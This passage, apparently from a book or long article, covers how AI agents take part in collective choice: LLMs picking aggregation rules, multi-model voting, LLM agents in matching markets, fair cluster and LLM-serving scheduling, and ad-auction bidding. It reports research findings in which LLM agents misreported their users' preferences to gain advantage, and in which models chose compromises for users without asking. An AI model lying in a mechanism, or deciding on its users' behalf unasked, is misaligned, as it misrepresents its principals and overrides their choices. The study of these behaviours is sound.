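The friends might skip the ballot and let one language model choose for all of them. The model then needs a rule for combining their preferences, and must pick one itself if nobody has specified one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether models treat that choice as theirs to make.

In this study from August 2026, two users each rate five options, and two reasonable rules select different options. The first rule selects the option with the highest total rating. The second selects the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither user is very unhappy. One case had these ratings.

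| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Du gave 1,200 such conflicts, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When the prompt left open who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, usually without asking. When the users kept the choice for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option. Instead, they explained which option each rule would favour and asked the users to decide. When the users handed the choice to the model, all three models always recommended one option.

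They did not recommend the same one. When the choice was delegated to the models, they picked the option with the highest total in these shares of cases.

| Model | Invented ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81% | 86% |

In the case above, GPT and Qwen chose C, and Claude chose D. The models could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use, so faulty arithmetic does not explain the differences. The models also did not follow fixed policies. When Du repeated an identical prompt that left the choice open, GPT changed its recommendation in 8 per cent of cases, Qwen in 10 per cent and Claude in 20 per cent.

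Users who rely on such a model have therefore not agreed to any particular compromise, and switching to another company's model could change who gets their way. The models will let users make the choice themselves, which suggests an easy remedy, at least for two users and a short list of options. The users can name the rule or tell the model to ask them.

Specifying the rule doesn't stop users from exaggerating their ratings. If the model picks the highest total, the first user can raise their rating of D from 4 to 10, and D wins by 14 to 10. Users may also distort what they tell their own representatives. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models this as a game in which people decide how much of their preferences to reveal to the AI that will act for them. A strategy-proof rule among the agents would remove a user's reason to mislead their agent,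 provided the agent faithfully reports what it has learned.

### Voting to find a correct answer

Developers also let several models vote on the answer to a mathematical or legal question. The procedure looks the same as the friends' vote on a holiday, but here the principals have no conflict of interests to settle because they all want the correct answer. A better-informed minority ought therefore to prevail. In the holiday vote, no independent fact shows that the losing side was mistaken.

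Voting can improve accuracy if the voters' errors are independent. Three such agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority on a yes-or-no question 78 per cent of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many vote. Letting agents discuss the question first can spread both good arguments and errors.

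In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. They ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer to 23.9 per cent of the questions on which they initially disagreed. A system that acts as soon as its agents agree would have acted on all of these wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a check after the debate. Each agent states a probability for every answer, and the system averages them. Using separate questions with known answers, it sets a threshold that the correct answer's average probability reaches about 95 per cent of the time. For a new question, it keeps every answer that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it, and otherwise it refers the question to a person. The check withheld action in 81.9 per cent of the 586 cases in which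 the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

Simpler rules that set a minimum probability caught a similar share of the errors. The more elaborate method also guarantees that, for questions like those used to set the threshold, the list of answers kept after a fixed number of rounds will include the correct one at least 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee applies to the list, so a single remaining answer can still be wrong.

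## Matching users to partners and places through their agents

The thirteen friends all had to travel to the same destination, but in a matching market each user wants a separate place, such as a job, a school or a nursery, and each place has limited room. The law or public opinion often rules out prices. For example, public nurseries don't auction their places, and many countries forbid the sale of kidneys for transplant. Instead, the users' agents can submit rankings, which a mechanism uses to assign everybody at once.

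Places also rank users. A company prefers some applicants to others, and a nursery follows official priorities, for example for children who live nearby or have a sibling there. Suppose each place can take one user. A blocking pair is a user and a place that prefer each other to their assigned partners. A matching is stable if it contains no blocking pair and nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner. If an applicant and a company form a blocking pair, they have a reason to ignore the matching and make their own arrangement. The economist Alvin Roth concluded that centralised matching systems almost always need stable results to survive.

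### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 that a stable matching always exists and gave a procedure for finding one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each need a nursery place for a child, and nurseries X, Y and Z have one place each.

| Parent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Carla | X | Y | Z |

| Nursery | Highest priority | Second | Lowest |
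|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ana | Carla | Ben |
| Y | Ben | Ana | Carla |
| Z | Ana | Ben | Carla |

The parents' agents submit their lists, and a program applies to each parent's first choice. Each nursery provisionally holds the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others. The program then sends each rejected parent's application to the next nursery on the list, which compares it with the one it already holds. The procedure ends when no nursery rejects anybody.

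| Round | Applications | X holds | Y holds | Z holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Y, Ben and Carla to X | Carla | Ana | – | Ben |
| 2 | Ben to Y | Carla | Ben | – | Ana |
| 3 | Ana to X | Ana | Ben | – | Carla |
| 4 | Carla to Y | Ana | Ben | – | Carla |
| 5 | Carla to Z | Ana | Ben | Carla | nobody |

The result is stable because any parent who prefers another nursery has already applied there and been rejected in favour of somebody with higher priority. Nurseries replace an applicant only with one of higher priority, so that nursery would still reject the parent.

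Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the parents. An unsuccessful application doesn't reduce the chance of getting a place elsewhere, because each nursery compares all its applicants equally, however late they apply. Ben lost X in the first round but could still take Y from Ana in the second. But Roth proved that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides, so an agent for the side offering places, such as a company's agent, might gain by misreporting which applicants it prefers.

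Ana and Ben would both like to swap, and a swap would leave Carla where she is. But Carla has higher priority than Ben at X, so she and X would then form a blocking pair. Whether the original matching is efficient depends on what the nurseries' rankings mean. If X and Y were companies, each would lose its favourite applicant in a swap, and the matching would be Pareto efficient for the two sides together. If the rankings are only administrative rules, only the parents' wishes matter, and the matching is inefficient. From here on, "efficient" means efficient for the users alone.

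*School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites a finding that about 4,300 New York pupils in 2006–7 could have attended a school they preferred without harming anyone else. It also describes an Amsterdam case in which an appeals court refused to let pupils swap places. The court objected that a pupil could get ahead of others with higher priority, and that pupils would apply to popular schools they didn't want to have something to trade.

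### Top trading cycles

Top trading cycles lets users exchange their priorities. The program draws an arrow from each parent to their favourite remaining nursery, and from each nursery to the remaining parent with the highest priority. The arrows always form at least one loop. The program gives each parent in a loop the nursery their arrow points to, removes the matched parents and nurseries, and repeats the procedure with the rest.

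In the example, the arrows run from Ana to Y, from Y to Ben, from Ben to X and from X back to Ana. Ana therefore gets Y and Ben gets X.

| Mechanism | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | X, second choice | Y, second choice | Z, third choice |
| Top trading cycles | Y, first choice | X, first choice | Z, third choice |

This matching is efficient. Parents in the first loop get their first choice, and later parents get their favourite of the remaining places, so they could do better only by taking a place from somebody who left earlier. The mechanism is also strategy-proof. If a parent could get a nursery by pointing to it, that option remains open until the parent leaves, so trying for better ones first is safe. But the matching isn't stable, because Carla and X form a blocking pair.

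### Three more mechanisms

Carla ends up at Z either way, so her priority at X held back Ana and Ben without helping her. **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance**, which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, prevents this. It runs deferred acceptance and looks for applicants who temporarily held a place, caused somebody else's rejection and later lost the place. Carla did this at X. The program deletes X from her list and starts again, and Ana and Ben now get their first choices. In Kesten's original version, the program deletes X only if Carla has agreed to waive her priority. Applicants can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, but it is hard for them to work out how.

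The **Boston mechanism**, which Boston's public schools formerly used, makes each acceptance final immediately. In the first round, Ana gets Y and Carla gets X. Ben is left with Z, although he had the highest priority at Y. If his agent had falsely ranked Y first, he would have got it.

Lies like this can make the mechanism look better than it is. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, found that under the Boston rules 71 per cent of participants got the first choice on the list they submitted, but only 28.5 per cent got their true first choice.

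**Random serial dictatorship** puts the users in a random order and gives each in turn their favourite remaining place. It ignores how the places rank the users. In the example, none of the six possible orders produces a stable matching.

| Mechanism | Stable | Efficient | Strategy-proof for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted | in a weaker sense | yes | in a weaker sense |
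| Boston | no | yes | no |
| Random serial dictatorship | no | yes, once the order is fixed | yes |
| Top trading cycles | no | yes | yes |

The first two columns assume honest lists.

### Language models in the market

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino compared these five mechanisms with free negotiation. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. Each market had five users and five places, and an LLM agent acted for each user. The models were GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers presented the markets as job searches, high school admissions or nursery allocation, and used five sets of rankings. They ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 21,000 matchings.

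Each agent saw everybody's rankings. The researchers chose full information because it makes profitable lies easiest to find, so it is a severe test of honesty.

LLM agents represented the places as well as the users in the negotiations. In the passive form, a program randomly paired users' agents with places' agents in each round, and a user's agent could talk, apply or withdraw. In the active form, the user's agent chose whom to contact and could talk or apply. An accepted application was final, and the market closed when everyone had a partner or after 30 rounds. Nobody could offer money, unlike in the LLM marketplaces discussed later.

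The table summarises the results across the 30 combinations of setting, rankings and model.

| Market | Stable matchings | Efficient matchings |
|---|---|---|
| Passive negotiation | at most 60% | at most 46% |
| Active negotiation | mostly below 70% | mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | at least 86% | depends on the rankings |
| Random serial dictatorship | depends on the rankings | at least 99% |
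| Top trading cycles | depends on the rankings | mostly 80–100% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | depends on the rankings | mostly 60–100% |

Active negotiation produced stable matchings in 99 to 100 per cent of trials in three combinations, and with one set of rankings GPT's matchings were efficient in 84 to 93 per cent of trials. But these successes depended on the particular rankings, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

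### Honesty and strategy-proofness

Agents submitted honest lists in 99 to 100 per cent of cases under random serial dictatorship and nearly as often under deferred acceptance. They lied most under the Boston mechanism. These results fit the theory, but those for top trading cycles do not. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, yet the honesty rates of Gemini's agents under it were mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which isn't strategy-proof. GPT's agents were generally more honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism.

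These lies made the matchings less efficient. With two of the five sets of rankings, honest lists would have produced an efficient matching under deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. Deferred acceptance produced efficient matchings most often, although the other two are meant to be more efficient.

An agent may not realise that a mechanism is strategy-proof. This is easier to recognise in random serial dictatorship, where an agent's list is used only on its turn, to select the best remaining place, than in top trading cycles, where the loops are harder to follow. Familiarity may also matter. Some agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither, so they had probably learned about it in training. The experiment can't show whether the agents that lied had misunderstood the rules or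 had tried too hard to outwit the others. It also doesn't show whether newer models, or GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, would make the same mistakes.

The wording also affected the agents' behaviour, although the market setting does not change the best strategy. The agents were less honest when the places were described as companies than when they were described as schools or nurseries, most noticeably with GPT. Across all seven types of market, 60 per cent of the job matchings were efficient, compared with 67 per cent in the other two settings.

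The researchers also checked whether agents that lied got a better place than they would have if everybody had been honest. They often did under the Boston mechanism, but under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism they often got a worse one, even when the rankings made a profitable lie possible. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own lie, because other agents may have lied in the same trial.

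The study is harder to check because its appendix gives the same description of the rules for deferred acceptance as for the efficiency-adjusted version, including the step that deletes places from users' lists. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since the agents' honesty differed between the two versions under almost every condition, which would be unlikely if they had read identical rules.

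### How people compare

People are usually less honest in such experiments, but the rates vary widely. Chen and Sönmez's participants were students who knew only their own payoffs. Cerrone and colleagues gave students full information and let them play 20 rounds. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) had parents rank seven schools once, with £55 at stake for the top choice. The table shows the percentage of honest lists.

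| Participants | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Top trading cycles | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, realistic preferences | 72% | – | 50% | 14% |
| Students, random preferences | 56% | – | 43% | 28% |
| Students, 20 rounds | 45–55% | 65–70% | – | – |
| Parents | 26% | 29% | – | – |
| LLM agents, two sets of rankings | 95% | 87% | – | – |

Some of the variation comes from how the researchers measured honesty. Under deferred acceptance, Chen and Sönmez ignored mistakes ranked below a student's local school because those mistakes couldn't affect the result, whereas Freer and colleagues counted any change to the list as a lie. According to Freer and colleagues, earlier experiments with deferred acceptance found rates of honesty from 16 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

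The fairest comparison is with Cerrone and colleagues, because the LLM experiment borrowed their instructions and some of their rankings. The agents were more honest than the students under both mechanisms. The students were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism than under deferred acceptance, and Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may tell the truth under it because it is too complicated to exploit. The LLM agents, however, tried to exploit it more often than deferred acceptance, usually without much success.

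The evidence on people and top trading cycles is mixed. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, found people about as honest under it as under deferred acceptance. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, found them more honest under it when they had full information. The LLM agents also had full information but were less honest under top trading cycles. (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino cite the 2006 experiment for honesty rates of 56 to 72 per cent under top trading cycles, but those are its figures for deferred acceptance.)

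Under deferred acceptance, 74 per cent of the parents misreported their preferences. Only 13 per cent got a worse school as a result, by an average of 2.4 places on their true list, and none got a better one. Most parents had passed a quiz on the rules, so explaining the mechanism wasn't enough to prevent these losses, but an agent that submitted its user's true ranking would have done so.

Honest agents could also make the efficiency-adjusted mechanism more useful. With the parents' own lists, it produced an efficient matching in only 2.6 per cent of simulated markets. When Freer and colleagues replaced enough of those lists with true ones to make 90 per cent honest, it did so in 72 per cent. This benefit could disappear if agents became better at finding profitable lies. That is a reason to prefer a strategy-proof mechanism for software, even if people rarely exploit mechanisms that are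 not strategy-proof.

### Whether the agent knows what its user wants

In the LLM experiment, each agent's prompt included a "True Preference List" and an instruction to aim as high on the list as possible. To report its preferences truthfully, the agent only had to copy the list. A real user may never have ranked the options, so the agent would have to infer a ranking from conversations and past choices, which the experiment didn't test.

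It also left out strategic behaviour by the places, whose rankings were fixed under all five mechanisms. This is realistic for nurseries with official priorities but less so for companies, whose own agents might misreport their rankings. But agents in a real market would rarely know everybody's rankings. Pais and Pintér found that people were much more likely to be honest when they lacked information about others, and the same may be true of LLM agents.

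Strategy-proofness doesn't protect users from an agent that misunderstands them. Suppose Ana's agent wrongly believes that she prefers X to Y. Under deferred acceptance, she gets X and Ben gets Y, as before. Under top trading cycles, Ana and X now point to each other, so she gets X immediately and Ben gets Y. Both parents lose their first choice, although Ben's agent reported his preferences correctly.

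## Dividing a computer cluster among users' jobs

Unlike a nursery place, the capacity of a computer cluster can be split. A cluster is a group of machines shared by many users, often within one company and without a charge for each use. Their jobs consist of many small tasks, each of which needs some processors and some memory. Without a rule, every user would gain by taking as much as possible, so a program called the scheduler divides the cluster. The users, or the software that submits their jobs, adapt to the scheduler's rule.

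Some users adapt by cheating. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues report two cases they heard about from operators. A Yahoo cluster ran MapReduce, which processes data in a map phase and then a reduce phase, and reserved separate slots for each phase. One user noticed that map slots were scarce and wrote jobs that did the map work during the reduce phase. Another search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation, so users put infinite loops in their code to keep the processors busy.

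Users can also easily trick a scheduler that tries to use as much hardware as possible. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the slides for a talk by the same researchers, describes a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB of memory. Two users run tasks that each need 1 processor and 2 GB. If one user claims to need 2 processors per task, that user's tasks appear to fill the cluster, so the scheduler prefers them.

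### Equalising dominant shares

With a single resource, schedulers commonly use max-min fairness. Each user gets an equal share, and whatever one user doesn't need goes to the others. If one of three users wants only 20 per cent of the processors, the other two get 40 per cent each.

The meaning of an equal share is less obvious when users need different resources. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A user's dominant resource is the one of which each task needs the largest fraction of the cluster's total. A's is memory, because each task takes 2/9 of the memory and 1/9 of the processors. B's is processors, because each task takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory.

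Dominant resource fairness (DRF) applies max-min fairness to the users' shares of their dominant resources. The scheduler repeatedly starts a task for the user whose dominant share is lowest. If A goes first, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Starts a task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| 2 | B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
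| 3 | A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| 4 | B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| 5 | A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

All the processors are now allocated. A runs three tasks and holds two thirds of the memory, while B runs two tasks and holds two thirds of the processors.

### Four properties

Ghodsi and colleagues wanted a rule with four properties. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) defines them for *n* users, where user *i*'s utility uᵢ(Aᵢ) is the dominant share that the user can use from its allocation Aᵢ.

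- **Sharing incentive:** uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ 1/*n*, so no user would do better with its own separate *n*th of the cluster. Half the cluster is 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 of A's tasks or 1.5 of B's. Under DRF they run 3 and 2.
- **Envy-freeness:** uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ), so no user would prefer another's allocation. With B's 6 processors and 2 GB, A could run only half a task. With A's 3 processors and 12 GB, B could run only one.
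- **Pareto efficiency:** DRF leaves 4 GB of memory idle, but neither user could run more tasks with it, because both also need processors and none are free.
- **Strategy-proofness:** here, what users report is how much of each resource their tasks need.

The argument for strategy-proofness is short if tasks are divisible and every user needs some of every resource. DRF then gives all users the same dominant share *s*, the largest that the resources allow. Suppose one user lies and the common share becomes *s*′.

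If *s*′ is smaller than *s*, the liar now holds at most *s*′ of any resource, including its true dominant one, so it can run fewer tasks than before. If *s*′ is at least as large as *s*, all the other users get at least as much of every resource as before, including the resource that ran out when everyone was honest. That leaves no more of it for the liar than before, and all of the liar's tasks need it, so the liar can't run more tasks.

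The infinite loops from the search company would therefore backfire under DRF. If A doubled its processor use with such loops, every task it ran would take 2/9 of each resource. DRF would then equalise the dominant shares at one half, and A would run 2.25 tasks instead of 3.

### Equal division and an artificial market

The simplest alternative is to give each user half of every resource. Nobody can gain by lying because the split doesn't depend on what users report, but A would leave 2.25 processors idle and B would leave 7.5 GB unused. Another rule, asset fairness, adds up each user's shares of all resources and equalises the totals. In an example from the talk, the cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB. One user needs 2 processors and 2 GB per task, and the other needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Asset fairness gives the first user only 43 per cent of each resource, less than the half it would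 get from an equal split.

Economists often recommend competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone receives the same amount of artificial money, and the market sets prices at which all participants can buy what they want most without demand exceeding supply. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen trace the idea to Foley (1967) and Varian (1974) in *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*.

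Suppose A and B have 90 tokens each. In equilibrium, a processor costs 18 tokens and a gigabyte costs 1. One of A's tasks then costs 22 tokens and one of B's costs 55, so A can afford 4.09 tasks and B can afford 1.64. Together they use all the processors and memory. A holds 91 per cent of its dominant resource and B holds 55 per cent of its own.

B can do better by claiming that each of its tasks needs 2 GB of memory instead of 1. Memory now appears scarcer, so its price rises to 2.5 tokens and the price of a processor falls to 15. Because B spends most of its tokens on processors, each of its tasks now costs only 50 tokens, even with the memory it doesn't need, and it can run 1.8 of them. A's tasks become more expensive, so A can run only 3.6. Under DRF, the same lie would change nothing, because B's dominant resource would still be processors and there is enough spare memory to cover the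 false claim.

The table compares the rules, with the number of tasks for the cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB.

| Rule | A's tasks | B's tasks | Sharing incentive | Envy-free | Pareto efficient | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 2.25 | 1.5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Asset fairness | 2.52 | 2.16 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal-incomes market | 4.09 | 1.64 | yes | yes | yes | no |
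| DRF | 3 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The market has another disadvantage. When a user leaves and frees its resources, prices change, and a remaining user can end up with less than before. On a busy cluster, this can happen every time a job finishes. Under DRF, a departure never reduces anybody else's allocation if all users need some of every resource.

One argument for the market is its higher output. For tasks like these, the market picks the allocation with the largest product of the users' dominant shares, much as Nash's rule does for the postmen. Network engineers call this proportional fairness. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) prefers it to DRF for clusters where jobs arrive at random and leave when finished, and considers strategy-proofness less important there. B's lie worked because A needed mostly memory. On a cluster where the other jobs keep changing, a user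 may not know which lie would help, but a program that submits jobs all day could learn which claims tend to work.

### DRF on real clusters

The schedulers that DRF was meant to replace divided each machine into identical slots, such as 14 per machine, and gave users equal numbers of slots. Ghodsi and colleagues examined the tasks run on a 2,000-machine Facebook cluster during October 2010 and found that most either left part of their slot unused or needed more than it contained. Changing the number of slots doesn't solve this, because too few leave hardware idle and too many make the machines run short of memory and slow down badly.

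The researchers built DRF into Mesos, a program that lets several data-processing systems share a cluster, and tested it on machines rented from Amazon with two users whose demands changed over time. When one user needed mainly memory and the other mainly processors, each held about 70 per cent of its dominant resource. When both needed mainly processors, each held about 50 per cent. DRF also gave higher throughput than slots in a test with two types of job, and it shortened completion times in a simulation based on a week of Facebook's jobs. These tests measured how quickly and evenly the cluster did its work, but not whether users stopped gaming the scheduler, so the evidence for that comes from the proof.

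DRF has since spread to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) identifies DRF as the theoretical basis of fair sharing in Kueue, which manages job queues in Kubernetes. Kube-Batch, a Kubernetes scheduler for large computing jobs, also implements DRF. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) presents a faster method that calculates the final allocation directly instead of repeating the loop for every task.

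### Tasks that don't fit

The proofs assume that tasks can be divided and that the cluster works like one large machine. If tasks can't be divided, the error is still small as long as every machine is big enough to run any task. According to an online summary of *Dominant Resource Fairness*, the difference between two users' dominant shares then deviates from the ideal by at most one task of the largest size.

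Unequal machines are a bigger problem. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, split the 9 processors and 18 GB between one server with 1 processor and 14 GB and another with 8 processors and 4 GB. A can then run at most one task on each server, so it cannot run the three that DRF assigns to it. Clusters with unequal servers are common, and one of Google's contained ten different types of server.

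Wang and colleagues extended DRF to equalise users' dominant shares of the whole pool within each server's limits. In their example, if tasks are divisible, each user gets about 38 per cent of its dominant resource instead of 67 per cent. The extended rule remains envy-free and Pareto efficient, and users cannot gain by lying, even as a group. It guarantees the sharing incentive only in a weaker sense, because unequal servers can be divided equally in many ways.

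Adding hardware can also make a user worse off. If the original cluster's memory doubles to 36 GB, each of A's tasks takes 1/9 of both resources. Equalizing dominant shares then gives A 4.5 tasks and cuts B from 2 tasks to 1.5. According to the talk, any rule that is Pareto efficient and provides a sharing incentive can cause such losses.

### Changing demands and lost output

DRF ignores past use. Suppose B keeps the whole cluster busy in the morning while A has nothing to run, and both need all of it in the afternoon. DRF splits the cluster equally in the afternoon. A scheduler that equalised their total use over the day would give A the entire afternoon. But B would then lose its afternoon share for having used machines that nobody else wanted, and might leave them idle in the morning to save its share for more urgent work. One compromise is to give past use less weight as time passes.

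Users also may not know in advance what their tasks will need. Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that the operator can measure actual consumption instead of asking users. Measurement prevents false reports but not wasteful code such as the infinite loops, so the rule still shouldn't reward waste.

Dividing a cluster fairly can reduce the total work it does. In the cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB, the two users' dominant shares add up to 1.33 under DRF and 1.45 under the market. The loss can be much larger. Suppose one user needs only processors, another needs only memory, and eight others need equal fractions of both. DRF gives each of the ten users 1/9 of its dominant resource, for a total of 1.11, but the total would be 2 if the first two users had the cluster to themselves. As more users like the other eight join, DRF's total approaches half of the maximum.

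That maximum is a harsh standard because it leaves eight users with nothing. *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2022) instead compares DRF with the best total that a fair allocation can achieve, and presents mechanisms that come closer to that total while keeping DRF's four properties. These mechanisms also count against the 2011 talk's conjecture that DRF is the only "reasonable" policy that is strategy-proof and guarantees each user its share.

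### One user with several accounts

The proof of strategy-proofness covers users who misstate their demands, but not users who open extra accounts. If B opens a second account, DRF gives each of the three accounts a dominant share of 40 per cent. B's two accounts then run 2.4 tasks between them, up from 2, and A drops from 3 tasks to 1.8. Bidders who use false names exploit auctions in a similar way.

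A company can prevent this more easily than an open network can, because it knows its employees. It can assign a share to each person or team, however many accounts they use, and give larger weights to those that should get more. The choice of unit matters even without fraud. In Kube-Batch's design document *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the scheduler calculates a share for each job. Under that rule alone, a user could gain by splitting the same work into more jobs.

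### Sharing access to language models

AI jobs compete mainly for graphics processors (GPUs), and simple rules for sharing them often work badly. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 AI jobs and 64 GPUs. Rules such as "first come, first served" and "shortest job first" achieved only 45 to 67 per cent utilisation, and up to 156 jobs waited more than half an hour.

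Providers of language models must also divide one model's capacity among many users. Handling requests in order of arrival can let one heavy user delay everybody else, and capping each user's requests per minute wastes capacity when few users are active. *Equinox* (2025) describes a better method, the Virtual Token Counter, which counts the tokens, or word fragments, in each user's requests and answers so far and next serves the waiting user with the lowest total. This is max-min fairness with tokens as the only resource.

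Like slots, tokens are a poor measure of what a user consumes. A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time. It also stores intermediate results for each request in memory, in the KV cache. Two users with the same token count can therefore place very different loads on the hardware. *Equinox* instead schedules by two counts, one for the service that users experience and one for how efficiently their requests use the system.

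LLM providers usually process several requests together in a batch. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) limits how much the requests in a batch may differ in their progress or their use of the KV cache, and proves throughput guarantees under this limit. Because providers charge by the token, they don't charge customers for the burden their requests place on others in the batch. The limit also caps this burden.

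LLM agents make fair sharing even harder, because one assignment may require a long chain of requests, each dependent on the last. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (November 2026) points out that delays add up along the chain, so treating requests or tokens equally doesn't ensure that agents are treated equally. If every request waits two seconds, a person with one question loses two seconds, while an agent that needs 30 successive answers loses a minute. The paper proposes to measure how much sharing slows down each agent's whole assignment, and to use that measure to coordinate every part of the serving system.

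If the provider gives each agent an equal share, the agents' principals may get unequal shares. An agent can start subagents, and a user can run ten agents as easily as one. A user with ten agents would get ten shares, just as B got two by opening a second account.

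## Bidding agents in online advertising auctions

Search engines and websites sell their advertising space, often one click or one view at a time, in auctions that each take a fraction of a second. Programs now routinely do the bidding. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, estimate that the *New York Times* website alone could sell more than 25 million ad views a day with only one ad per page.

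### From a search to a payment

Suppose somebody searches for "Hawaii". The search engine finds the advertisers that have bid on this word, each bid being the most the advertiser says it will pay for a click. It lists their ads from the highest bid to the lowest, and users click most on the ad at the top. An advertiser pays only if the user clicks its ad, and the price is the next-highest bid below its own.

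*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) analyses this rule, known as GSP. With a single ad slot, it is an ordinary second-price auction. Google's version multiplies each bid by a quality score, which depends partly on how often users click on the ad, and charges the lowest amount that would have kept the ad in its place. An ad with a bid of $3 and a score of 2 therefore beats one with a bid of $4 and a score of 1, and the advertiser pays $2 a click.

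GSP replaced a rule under which advertisers paid their own bids. Edelman and colleagues illustrate the problem with that rule using two slots, which receive 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to beat the third, the first bids $2.02, the second bids $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other until the price reaches about $3. The second then does better to drop back to $2.01 and take the lower slot, and the cycle repeats. Advertisers bought bidding robots to keep up, and the one with the fastest robot had a large advantage. Google introduced GSP in February 2002, and Yahoo later adopted it.

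### Why honesty can be expensive

Under GSP, an advertiser's bid determines which slot it gets but not the price it pays for that slot, and lower slots are cheaper. Suppose the two slots receive 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If all three advertisers bid honestly, the first pays $4 a click and gains 200 × (10 − 4) = $1,200 an hour. If it bids only $3, it drops to the second slot and loses one click an hour, but it pays $2 a click and gains 199 × (10 − 2) = $1,592.

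Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, which charge each bidder for the loss it causes the others, remove this temptation. The top advertiser would pay $4 for the one click that the second advertiser loses and $398 for the 199 clicks that the third loses.

| Payment rule | Gain from bidding $10 | Gain from bidding $3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | $1,200 | $1,592 |
| VCG | $1,598 | $1,592 |

GSP can lead to the same payments as VCG if advertisers lower their bids by the right amounts. If the second advertiser bids $2.01 instead of $4, the first pays $402 for its 200 clicks, as under VCG, and no advertiser gains by changing its bid. Edelman and colleagues proved that GSP always has an equilibrium with VCG's positions and payments. But advertisers need to know a good deal about their rivals to find it, whereas under VCG they could state their values. They suggest that search engines kept GSP because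 VCG is hard to explain and would bring in less money until advertisers stopped bidding below their values.

### Agents with a target

With automatic bidding, advertisers give an agent a goal and some limits instead of choosing each bid themselves. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) gives a typical instruction: get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day, $2 a click on average and $10 on any one click. When an ad space comes up for auction, a model predicts how likely the user is to click or buy, and the agent uses this prediction to set a bid.

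Such an agent may have reason to bid dishonestly even in a second-price auction. Suppose its advertiser wants as much total value as possible without spending more than that value. Two ad spaces, each worth $10 to the advertiser, are sold in separate auctions, where the highest rival bids are $4 and $14.

| Bid on each space | Spaces won | Value | Spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (honest) | 1 | $10 | $4 | $6 |
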